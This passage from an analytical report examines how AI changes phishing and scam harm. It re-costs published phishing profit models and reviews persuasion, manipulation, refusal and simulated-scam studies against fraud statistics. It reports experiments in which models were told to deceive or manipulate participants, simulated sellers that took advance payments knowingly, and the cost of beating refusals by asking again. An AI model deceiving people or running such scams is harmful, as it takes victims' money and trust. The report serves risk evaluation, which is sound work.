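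However, the attacker could also have sent everyone the same generic email. In the trial, 14 of the 300 people with public profiles who were sent the generic human email clicked on it. At that rate, sending it to all 4,010 people would get 187 clicks and bring in about $600 at almost no cost, which is slightly more profitable than writing by hand. Without AI, this attacker would therefore send the generic email, so the uplift is +$680 rather than −$1,800.

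The result depends on how much a click is worth. This table shows the most profitable method at a wage of $5.47 an hour, ignoring setup costs.

| Value of a click | Best method without AI | Best method with AI | Change in clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $0.56 | Generic email | Generic email | 0 |
| $0.56 to $3.30 | Generic email | AI-personalized | +213 |
| $3.30 to $4.34 | Written by hand | AI-personalized | −563 |
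| More than $4.34 | Written by hand | Written by hand | 0 |

At the US wage, the last two boundaries rise to $20.85 and $28.52, so AI adds 213 clicks over a much wider range.

A click is worth the conversion rate times the money taken from each victim. If each victim loses $136, a click is worth $0.82 at a conversion rate of 0.6%, $3.20 at 2.35% and $10.74 at 7.9%. At $5.47 an hour, the AI adds 213 clicks at the two lower rates and none at the highest. The middle value is only ten cents below the point where the result changes, and the boundaries are based on 14 clicks in one group and 24 in another, so an evaluator should not rely heavily on their exact values.

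The evaluator should first find the attacker's most profitable method with AI and without it, and only then compare the harm. An evaluator who compares AI emails directly with human ones is assuming that the attacker would otherwise have hired a person, which many would not have done.

The negative result also applies only to this list of people. An attacker who switches to AI saves 468 hours of writing and may use some of that time to attack another organization, which would add harm that the table leaves out.

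### Re-costing a published profit model

Heiding and colleagues built the most detailed public model of phishing profits. It calculates:

**profit per hour = (m × p × q − w × t − C)/t**

Here m is the payoff from a victim, p the chance of a click, q the conversion rate, w the hourly wage, t the hours spent on each recipient and C the other costs of each email. (The paper prints its cost equation with a minus sign in front of C, but the published profits match the version above.)

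The human expert's best case is a conversion rate of 7.9% and an hourly wage of $2.25. Each email brings in $136 × 54.2% × 7.9% = $5.82 on average. Half an hour's work and a cent for domains cost about $1.14, which leaves $4.69 per email, or $9.40 an hour. The fully automated AI earns $342 an hour in the same case.

Most of that gap arises because, as noted earlier, the model counts 30 minutes of the expert's time for each recipient of a shared email. At 75 seconds per recipient, the expert earns about $277 an hour. With the preprint's wage of $5.47, the same correction raises the expert's profit from $6 to $273 an hour, compared with $339 for the AI.

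The control group's spam email needs the same correction, because the model includes 15 minutes per recipient for it. The table shows the best case for all four groups.

| | Published profit per hour | Recalculated profit per hour | Recalculated profit per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | $2.70 | $126 | $1.21 |
| Expert email | $9.40 | $277 | $5.76 |
| AI | $342 | $342 | $5.70 |
| AI checked by a person | $141 | $79 | $5.80 |

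The last row falls for a different reason. The researchers seem to have calculated an hourly profit for each email and averaged the results, which gives the quickest emails too much weight. Dividing total profit by total time gives $79.

In the published figures, the AI earns 36 times as much per hour as the expert. After the correction, it earns 1.2 times as much per hour and slightly less per recipient. The remaining hourly gap depends on the model's assumption that each AI email takes one minute of labor, although Heiding and colleagues say that full automation needs no manual time. With no labor, profit per hour is undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. Profit per hour is useful when an attacker is short of labor, and profit per recipient is useful when targets are scarce.

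Heiding and colleagues reply that one email will not suit larger, mixed groups, so the expert would have to write a new version for each kind of recipient. This is a good reason not to extend the $277 to millions of people, but it doesn't justify counting the cost of a separate email for each person. Dividing 4,010 people into groups of 24 and spending half an hour on each group would take about 84 hours, compared with 2,005 hours for individual emails. A shared email can also lose much of its appeal and still match the AI's hourly profit. If 100 people received it, a click rate of 16% would be enough. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly click rates fall as groups become larger and more varied, so an evaluator would need to test several group sizes.

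The other inputs are also uncertain. The three conversion rates come from marketing. They are 0.6% (real estate, the lowest of any industry), 2.35% (the median) and 7.9% (food and beverages, the highest). Heiding and colleagues note that phishing could have a higher conversion rate than marketing if people who fall for one trick are likely to fall for the next, or a lower one if people become suspicious after clicking. The estimated harm is 13 times greater at the highest rate than at the lowest.

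The $136 payoff is an average of industry estimates. According to the paper, the attacks behind it include some that yielded passwords nobody could use. The conversion rate already removes clicks that earn nothing, so the model may count some failures twice. The average may also miss very large losses. If one victim in 1,000 loses $100,000, that adds $100 to the average loss.

The published break-even points come from dividing the $16,120 development cost by the AI's profit per recipient. The attacker needs to target 2,832 people at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle one and 45,860 at the lowest. Beyond those sizes, AI phishing pays better than an ordinary job at $2.25 an hour, but not necessarily better than phishing by hand. The paper says that AI becomes more profitable than the human expert at around 5,000 people, but its own costs and click rates imply roughly 15,500, even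 when the expert's full 30 minutes is charged for each recipient. If the expert could send the same email to a group of any size without a fall in clicks, the AI would never become more profitable.

Heiding and colleagues also estimate when screening emails with AI pays for itself, which belongs in the calculation if uplift includes what defenders do. Screening 1,000 emails costs $3.36 with GPT-5 and $8.94 with Claude Opus. At the lowest conversion rate, they find that screening pays for itself if phishing makes up at least 0.69% of email for GPT-5, or 1.12% for Claude Opus. The actual share is about 1%. But they appear to assume that everyone clicks on a phishing email that gets through. With a click rate of 54%, the thresholds rise to about 1.3% and 2.1%, so neither model would pay for itself at the lowest conversion rate, though both would at the highest.

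### Carrying the uncertainty through

A single figure for uplift doesn't show how little evaluators know about some of the inputs. They usually show this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the harm with and without AI, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

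If the factors simply multiply and are independent, an evaluator can approximate the result by hand. Suppose the 95% range for factor i runs from its central value divided by fᵢ to its central value times fᵢ. The total then has a range of the same kind, with:

**f = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …))**

The success rate in this example is the ratio of clicks on AI messages to clicks on human messages, measured at the university. The other rows are guesses.

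| Factor | With AI, as a multiple of without | 95% range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 3.3 to 30 | 66% |
| Success rate | 0.43 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 8% |
| Conversion rate | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 26% |
| Harm | 4.3 | 1.1 to 17 | 100% |

If attackers would cause $1 million of harm without AI, the central estimate is that AI would add $3.3 million, with a range from about $0.1 million to $16 million. Even a phishing trial large enough to measure the success rate perfectly would narrow that range only to about $1.2 million to $16 million. The evaluator would learn more by finding out how many extra attempts attackers make with AI.

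The expected harm is also higher than the central estimate, because the range extends much further above 4.3 than below it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as this formula assumes, the average is about 5.5, and the expected uplift is $4.5 million instead of $3.3 million. An evaluator who reports too narrow a range will therefore underestimate expected harm as well as uncertainty, even if the central estimate is correct.

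The shortcut of using averages fails when there is a binding limit. Suppose attackers can cash out at most 500 victims, and an AI-assisted campaign is equally likely to produce 200 potential victims or 1,000. The average is 600, so an evaluator who applies the limit to that average will predict 500 losses. The expected number is actually 350, because attackers cash out 200 victims half the time and 500 the other half. A simulation avoids this mistake by applying the limit in every run before averaging the results.

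Each run should also use the same values with and without AI for anything that AI doesn't change. If nobody knows whether a typical loss is $100 or $1,000, a run should not use $1,000 with AI and $100 without it. That would make AI appear to increase losses tenfold, when the difference comes only from uncertainty about the typical loss.

### Bayesian-network models

Some researchers organize these calculations as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing how they depend on each other. Each quantity has a set of probabilities, and new evidence about one changes the estimates for others.

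Jackson and colleagues propose using these networks to set thresholds for AI cyber risk. In their main example, phishing, they consider how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of targets, the attacker's infrastructure and the number of attacks, and how it helps defenders. Benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), red-team exercises and other evaluations would supply the probabilities. They aim to turn general concerns about phishing into measurable variables, and do not propose a definitive threshold.

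Murray and colleagues went further and put numbers into nine networks. Their phishing scenario covers amateurs who use social engineering and business email compromise against organizations with money or valuable data. The network starts with an AI system's benchmark score, written B below, which affects the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

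The network divides each attempt into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

**P(success) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × …**

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose an attack has three steps with success probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, so it succeeds 2% of the time. If AI raises the first probability to 15% and leaves the others alone, the attack succeeds 3% of the time, and harm rises by half.

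The inputs for a world without AI came from news reports, government agencies, police forces and security companies. A human expert reviewed each baseline model, and the researchers usually accepted the suggested corrections. For the world with AI, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts. There was no benchmark for social engineering, so the simulated experts had to infer how much AI would help with a phishing email from facts such as which hacking puzzles the AI could solve.

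The researchers checked this method on a ransomware scenario, for which nine human experts also gave estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. The humans also expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same bias affects the phishing scenario, its estimate of uplift is too low. But no panel of human experts estimated that scenario, and human estimates can be wrong even when experts agree. One of the nine apparently didn't notice that their figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the baseline.

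To see which factors matter most, Murray and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which divide a total change among its causes. When factors multiply, each one's share is the logarithm of the ratio by which it changed, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the logarithms. In the invented example that opened this topic, AI multiplied attempts by 10 and the success rate by 0.4. The natural logarithms are 2.30 and −0.92, so attempts get a share of 72% and the success rate gets −28%.

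Attempts per attacker did not have the largest share in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts gave reasons such as the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure. The result seems surprising for phishing, because one graphics processor can write 39 times as many emails in a week as a person. Both could be true if something other than writing limits the number of attempts, but the networks contain no measurements that would show whether it does. The phishing scenario had one of the two largest increases in the total number of attacks, which depends on the number of attackers as well as the attempts each makes.

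A factor can strongly affect the size of the estimate without being the main source of uncertainty. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in total harm. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Better data on how many attackers there are, how often they attack and how much victims lose may therefore improve the estimate more than a more precise click rate would.

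The networks have no separate factor for cash-out. If AI doubles the number of phishing attempts, estimated harm doubles too, unless whoever supplies the probability of success lowers it. An evaluator could fix this by adding cash-out capacity to the network and capping the number of victims at the number whose money the attacker can move. Field trials could also replace some of the experts' guesses, because click rates, minutes of work per target and the share of people who enter a password can all go directly into the network.

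## What current persuasion and misuse evaluations measure

Researchers test how persuasive AI models are, whether they refuse to take part in scams, and how convincing their phishing emails look. Most of these tests provide some evidence about the success rate or the conversion rate in the formula for expected harm. Few cover the number of attackers, how many attempts each one makes, or the loss per victim, and several have no human baseline.

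### Persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports one of the largest persuasion experiments. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

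Across all conditions, the models moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive. Giving it information about the participant added less than half a point. About 19% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it cannot show whether a person would have done better or worse.

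Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) added several human baselines in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
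| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI moved opinions 2.7 times as far as the random workers did, but only 1.6 times as far as the debaters. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the average AI system, after allowing for chance.

Much of this lead seems to come from how fast the AI writes. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters with eight hours of coaching. Participants also found the slower AI more humanlike. A romance scammer who sent 294 words in under a second would arouse suspicion. The slower AI is therefore probably a better guide to scams that imitate a person, though the faster AI may be a better guide to those that imitate a company's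 chatbot.

The human persuaders may also have been slower than real scammers. The researchers blocked pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text, but workers in a scam compound can paste from a script.

In the last experiment, either a canvasser from a fundraising firm or Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The share of people who gave was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift per donor was 12.9 pence larger. In the harm formula, the share who gave corresponds to the conversion rate and the average gift per donor to the loss per victim.

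*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deception more directly. People took a ten-question quiz while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they argued for.

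| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Fall in accuracy due to deceptive persuasion, in points | 15.1 | 7.8 |

The second row understates Claude's advantage. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong, so many of those counted as following a deceptive persuader would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. Subtracting these errors makes Claude's effect almost twice as large as that of the human persuaders, instead of 1.3 times. A scam evaluation needs a similar control group if people might do what the scammer wants without any persuasion.

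The human persuaders were online workers who wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with 70 for Claude, so they were not an especially strong baseline. The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the humans from the first experiment, although it was better at deception.

Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by roughly one point per question. After Claude argued for a wrong answer without shaking someone's confidence in the right one, that person followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Trust in the human persuaders did not fall in this way. This could matter in a long scam, where a single implausible message might make the victim doubt everything else. However, the quiz gave people many separate chances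 to catch the AI in an error, while a scammer can build a conversation around one consistent story.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. A third of participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, a third talked to a model with a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive, and the rest read cards that favored one side. The topics were public policy, health and finance.

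The finance task was the closest to fraud. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in local currency) between two invented funds, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. People in both AI groups were more likely than card readers to switch to the fund the researchers promoted and to stake the bonus. In the health task, where participants chose between invented supplements, the results were mixed. One AI group was less likely than the card readers to become more confident in the promoted choice.

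In the policy conversations, the model with manipulative instructions used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, and the other model did in 8.8%. But both models changed people's minds and behavior about equally often on most measures. An evaluator therefore cannot estimate a scam's success rate by counting manipulative tactics. Results from one country may not apply elsewhere, since participants in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons.

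Because the control group read cards, the study measures what a conversation with AI adds to reading one-sided information, not what AI adds to a human manipulator. Studies that do make the second comparison have found very different results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that much of this variation depends on context.

### From changing an opinion to taking money

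A change in average opinion does not show how many people would hand over money. Suppose an evaluator could score everyone's willingness to pay a stranger from 0 to 100, and that the average score is 20 and only people above 65 pay. If AI raises every score by 10 points, the only new payers are people who scored between 55 and 65 before, and the average does not show how many of them there are.

| Standard deviation of willingness | Share who pay without AI | Share who pay with AI | Ratio |
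|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.13% | 1.0% | 7.3 |
| 30 points | 6.7% | 12.2% | 1.8 |

The same ten-point change multiplies the number of victims by 7.3 in one population and by 1.8 in the other. Persuasion experiments do not measure how many people are already close to paying, which an evaluator would need to know to predict losses.

The experiments also start with people who have agreed to talk, so they provide evidence about the conversion rate but not the success rate. Conversations in the 2026 political experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that this level of attention would be hard to get outside a paid survey. Most people may stop responding to a scammer long before 14 minutes have passed.

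Volunteers may be easier to persuade than a scammer's targets because they trust the researchers not to harm them. But the people who reply to a scammer may be more trusting than the average volunteer. Studies of volunteers could therefore overestimate or underestimate how easily a scammer's targets are persuaded.

Persuasion may work differently in scams than in political arguments. Personal information made little difference to the political conversations, but AI personalization multiplied click rates by about 1.5 to 2.1 in the German university trial. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on people's attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on their behavior, so the model that is best at political persuasion might be only mediocre at scams.

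The donation experiment is the best evidence that AI's advantage can extend to real payments. But participants gave away at most £1 that they had just received, and the money went to a well-known charity. Someone asked to send their savings to a stranger has much more to lose and more reason to be suspicious.

Persuasion experiments are still practical because researchers can test many models on the same task and repeat the test whenever a new model comes out, without defrauding anyone. A sudden rise in persuasiveness could also warn companies and banks before losses appear. To check whether these experiments predict fraud, an evaluator could run the same five models through a persuasion experiment and a phishing trial. If the two abilities were unrelated, both tests would rank the models in the same order only once in 120 tries, so a match would be good evidence that the persuasion experiment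 is useful for predicting fraud.

### Refusal tests and simulated victims

A refusal test measures how often a model declines harmful requests, so the result depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) gave three older models several sets of hacking-related requests. The first came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the second from an earlier version of Meta's CyberSecEval. They wrote the third to resemble the everyday technical questions that an attacker might ask.

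| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with HarmBench requests | 8% | 13% | 34% |
| Complied with CyberSecEval requests | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Complied with everyday technical questions | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| Answered the everyday questions correctly | 55% | 52% | 33% |

Claude looks safest of the three models on the first set, but it complied with almost everything in the third. Many of those questions also have legitimate uses, so a model that refused them all would be much less useful to honest people. Counting refusals also misses cases where a model agrees to help and then gives a wrong answer, as the last row shows.

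Evaluators can make a refusal rate more informative by converting it into a cost per email. If a model refuses a share r of requests at random and the attacker keeps asking, the attacker needs an average of 1/(1 − r) requests per answer. At a 90% refusal rate, that is ten requests per email. At the German university trial's cost of about 3 cents per email, ten requests would cost at most 30 cents, still less than half the cost of a human-written email at the Russian average wage. In practice, refusals are not random, and a company may ban an account that keeps making harmful requests. But an attacker who can switch to an unrestricted open-weight model may lose very little from refusals or a ban.

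*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) measured how often buyers paid, rather than how often models refused. Ten models played the seller in a scam that offers a free item and asks the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. The same models played the buyers, with four personalities ranging from trusting to guarded. Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with an advance payment.

Some of the models went along with the conversation but agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery. A refusal test would count this as a failure even though the buyer was safe, but a test that scores the outcome would not. Scoring the outcome also catches 133 other conversations in which the seller recognized the scam and took the money anyway.

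The 61% figure depends on the mix of buyer personalities, so it does not estimate how often real people would pay. Each of the four personalities made up a quarter of the buyers, and only the guarded one resisted. Running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment, but a real scammer would also have to find interested buyers and cash out.

*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), another simulation study, defends this method as "safe, scalable, and reproducible" but acknowledges that simulations cannot fully capture how unpredictable people are. Simulations are probably most useful for comparing safeguards. A change that stops a model from taking money from even the most trusting simulated buyer is encouraging, even if the rate at which real people would be deceived is unknown.

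### Scoring phishing emails without sending them

Meta's CyberSecEval 3 uses another language model to score phishing attempts. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* also used language models to score 17,916 emails that five AI models wrote using people's Instagram posts. Three models answered eight yes-or-no questions about each email, such as whether it was persuasive and whether the sender seemed credible, and the majority answer counted. On a sample of 150 emails, the judges agreed with human annotators 98% of the time.

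That agreement shows that the models apply the labels much as people do, but it doesn't show that the labels predict clicks. The judges also called 99.7% of GPT-4's emails persuasive, 98.6% of Claude's and 97.5% of Gemini's, so even a model that got twice as many clicks could hardly score higher.

The researchers compared the AI emails with real phishing emails, and the judges called only 32.7% of the real ones persuasive. These real emails are a weak baseline. They came from a database of reported phishing, which leaves out any so convincing that nobody reported them. The researchers also kept only emails that AI models had classified as spear phishing, which they defined as personalized, but the judges found personalization in just 8.6% of them. The comparison therefore shows that AI emails look better than reported, mostly generic phishing, but not that they look better than a skilled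 human's work.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* also includes a survey in which 70 people rated emails from 1 (not at all suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious). The AI phishing emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. People who saw the AI phishing emails gave ordinary business emails an average of 3.11, so they found the AI phishing slightly less suspicious than legitimate email.

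But the emails were not addressed to these participants. The AI emails mentioned 17 to 50 names, places and other specific items, most of them invented, and usually only one or two details from the target's own posts. A stranger could not tell which details were false, but the target might notice at once. The genuine emails came from the old Enron archive, and other people's business messages can look odd out of context.

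*Engineered Persuasion* avoided this problem by writing emails for the 180 US workers who took part, using facts they had supplied. When the emails used only the name of the workplace, participants rated them 56.6 out of 100 for convincingness and said they would click 31.9% of the time. When the emails also used a job title, responsibilities, a coworker's name and a shared project, the rating rose to 64.3 and the click rate to 43.0%. Inaccurate details made emails less convincing, as when one message mentioned an events team that the participant's workplace didn't have.

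The survey participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, so the percentage who said they would click is a poor guide to real click rates. In the German field trial, only about 10% of staff clicked on AI-personalized emails. The relative increase from personalization may be more useful. Adding personal details multiplied the number of stated clicks by about 1.3 in the survey, and AI personalization also increased clicks in the field trial, though the two studies compared different kinds of email.

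The survey also covered reporting, which many phishing studies leave out. Based on the published percentages, people said they would report the email in about 25% of all responses at the lowest level of personalization and 16% at the highest. If real employees behave the same way, personalization could prolong a phishing campaign as well as increase clicks. *Engineered Persuasion* tested the effect of giving an AI more information, but it included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show how much AI would add to a human attacker's messages.

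### Why capability is only part of the risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that researchers too often treat a model's success on a test as evidence of danger. They divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will happen, and estimating the consequences. A test of whether a model can write a phishing email identifies a hazard, but covers only part of estimating how often it will happen.

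How often criminals use a capability also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more people at once, is easy for beginners to use, and gets past existing defenses. The consequences depend on which criminals adopt it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in new attackers. Most of these factors affect the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the loss per victim, three terms in the harm formula that capability tests usually leave out.

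Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who use phishing as one of their main examples, saw no sharp rise in reported phishing after the release of ChatGPT, even though AI-written emails are cheap and easy to produce. One count of attacks fell suddenly when a free domain-name service closed, which suggests that writing was not the main limit on phishers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that AI-written emails may matter less than capability tests suggest, because people could already write phishing emails and a phishing operation needs much more than text.

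This argument is convincing for generic phishing, where one message can go to millions of people. It is weaker for spear phishing, where researching and writing each message by hand took Heiding and colleagues about 34 minutes. The view that few criminals had adopted AI also looks dated, at least for romance scams, since the insiders Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT every day.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test many of them as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and need a way to set priorities. Both points seem right. An evaluator could use cheap tests to find out what models can do, then reserve expensive trials for capabilities that would remove a real limit on attackers. For example, skill at recruiting money mules might deserve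 a trial sooner than a slight improvement in writing password-reset emails.

They also recommend measuring how well attackers do without AI, comparing AI with the tools attackers already have, and including costs. With these additions, a capability test would come much closer to estimating marginal uplift.

### Comparing people with and without AI

RAND made the first of these comparisons for hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave a series of cybersecurity challenges to 157 people, ranging from novices to people with technical skills. Half had access to leading AI models.

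On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of the estimates of AI's effect were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

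The trial was too small to measure modest effects. Even if all 157 people had belonged to one skill group, the 95% margin of error for a difference between completion rates near 50% would be about 16 points, and splitting them by skill widens it. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 people in each group.

The design is still a good template for fraud research because it tests a person using AI. Most persuasion experiments compare AI working alone with a person working alone, but many scammers use AI to help with messages they send themselves. A person with AI might do better than either alone by choosing a good lure and leaving the writing to the AI, or might do worse, for example by spoiling a good draft.

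To adapt the design, an evaluator could recruit people with different amounts of sales or phishing experience and give a random half of them access to AI. Everyone would get the same number of hours and similar lists of consenting recipients, and the evaluator would count how many passwords the recipients entered on an imitation login page. The ratio of the two groups' counts would be a single measure that combines attempts, clicks and part of the conversion rate. To measure what a new model adds to existing ones, the evaluator would need to give the comparison group an older model instead of no AI.

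Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests. This suggests that refusals slow attackers down even when they don't stop them.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that this help gave them the basic skills or motivation to keep going. A similar effect in fraud would increase the number of attackers, because fewer people would give up. A fraud trial could test for this by letting participants stop at any time and recording how many in each group continued to the end.

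### What AI companies test

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models, listed persuasion as a major risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these with three categories that do not include persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing models for persuasion and manipulation before release, and would instead rely on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use the models.

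OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the change as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The framework now covers only harms that are instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Fraud seems to fall outside it if OpenAI can ban the scammers and banks can recover some of the money. But the harm may well be impossible to remedy for someone who has lost their savings through an irreversible transfer.

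Monitoring how people use a model after release could provide information that tests before release cannot. A company can count the accounts it catches running scams and estimate how many messages each one produces, which is evidence about the number of attackers and attempts. However, it can see this only after the harm has begun and only on its own models, and it rarely sees whether a victim paid. To estimate uplift, the company would still need to find out what the scammers did after it banned them.

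Google DeepMind published manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro in its model card and Frontier Safety Framework report, and experiments by Akbulut and colleagues expand on them. The experiments compare the model with information cards, not with human persuaders. The researchers say that they did not assess the use of AI to write deceptive content for other people to send, which includes most phishing, and that romance remains to be studied.

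Anthropic's 97% figure for appropriate responses to simulated romance scams also has no human baseline. It measures how the model behaves, not how much money a scammer could make with it. Meta's fraud threshold, which includes a comparison to black-market prices, comes closer to measuring marginal uplift.

The better human baselines described here come from outside the AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute supported the experiments with debaters and canvassers and commissioned RAND's trial of hacking. A similar trial of fraud could give companies a human baseline for testing new models.

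### Which factors each evaluation covers

In the table, "proxy" means a related measure, such as an opinion, a rating or a hacking result, and a dash means the evaluation does not cover the factor. None of these evaluations measures how much money real victims would lose.

| Evaluation | Attackers | Attempts per attacker | Success rate | Conversion rate | Loss per victim | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
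| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | – | – | – | Proxy | – | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | – | – | – | Proxy | Proxy | Online workers, debaters and canvassers |
| Liu and colleagues | – | – | – | Proxy | – | Paid online workers |
| Akbulut and colleagues | – | – | – | Proxy | – | None |
| Lukošiūtė and Swanda's refusal test | – | Proxy | – | – | – | None |
| Squire | – | Cost only | – | Simulated | – | None |
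| *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* | – | Cost only | Proxy | – | – | Reported phishing emails |
| *Engineered Persuasion* | – | – | Proxy | – | – | None |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy | – | – | People without AI |
| Phishing field trials | – | Cost, in some trials | Measured | Password entry, in some trials | – | Usually one or a few authors |

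## Checking the estimate against fraud records

Researchers can check an estimate of marginal uplift against recorded crime. If AI has doubled the number of people who lose money to one kind of scam, police and banks should be getting more reports of it. This check is useful because the records describe real losses, whereas much of the estimate comes from volunteers and guesses. But the records cover only fraud that somebody reports, and the number of reports can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

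Let A be the factor by which AI has changed the number of successful attacks, B the factor for everything else that changed that number, and r the factor by which the share of victims who report has changed. Then:

**ratio of recorded cases, later year to earlier year = A × B × r**

An evaluator can look up the left side but has to estimate B and r to find A.

### Attack counts

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, publishes a widely used count of phishing attacks. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists 1,069,681 attacks, up 10% from the previous quarter. The longer trend depends on the starting point. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* for the third quarter of 2023 lists 999,956 attacks, down from about 1.6 million in the first quarter. The latest total is 7% higher than the third-quarter figure but about a third lower than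 the first-quarter figure. Annual totals hardly changed between 2024 (3.76 million) and 2025 (3.8 million), according to APWG (2026).

These figures do not rule out a large effect from AI, because APWG counts phishing websites. Thousands of customized links can lead to one site, so an attacker who uses AI to write a different email to every victim may add nothing to the count. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) counts threats detected in email, and reports 2.4 billion for June 2026, compared with the 425,808 attacks APWG counted that month.

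Different counts can also move in opposite directions. In Japan, reports of phishing rose 24.5% in August 2026 while the number of malicious web addresses fell 8%, according to Security NEXT's *フィッシング攻撃の報告数が増加* (2026).

Scam attempts can rise much faster than the number of victims. In a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, the fraud-detection company BioCatch reports a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions in 2025. UK Finance, which represents the banks, recorded only a 7% rise in cases where a customer was tricked into sending money. If the two figures cover similar scams, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by about a third.

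### Losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. UK Finance recorded £1.28 billion in losses, up 4%. Much of that was card fraud, but £576 million, up 19%, was authorized push payment fraud, in which the victim makes the payment.

The table shows how some of the fraud categories closest to targeted deception have changed since 2023. The US figures count complaints, and the UK figures count bank accounts with a confirmed loss.

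| Kind of fraud | Cases in 2023 | Cases in 2025 | Change in cases | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US business email compromise | 21,489 | 24,768 | +15% | +3% |
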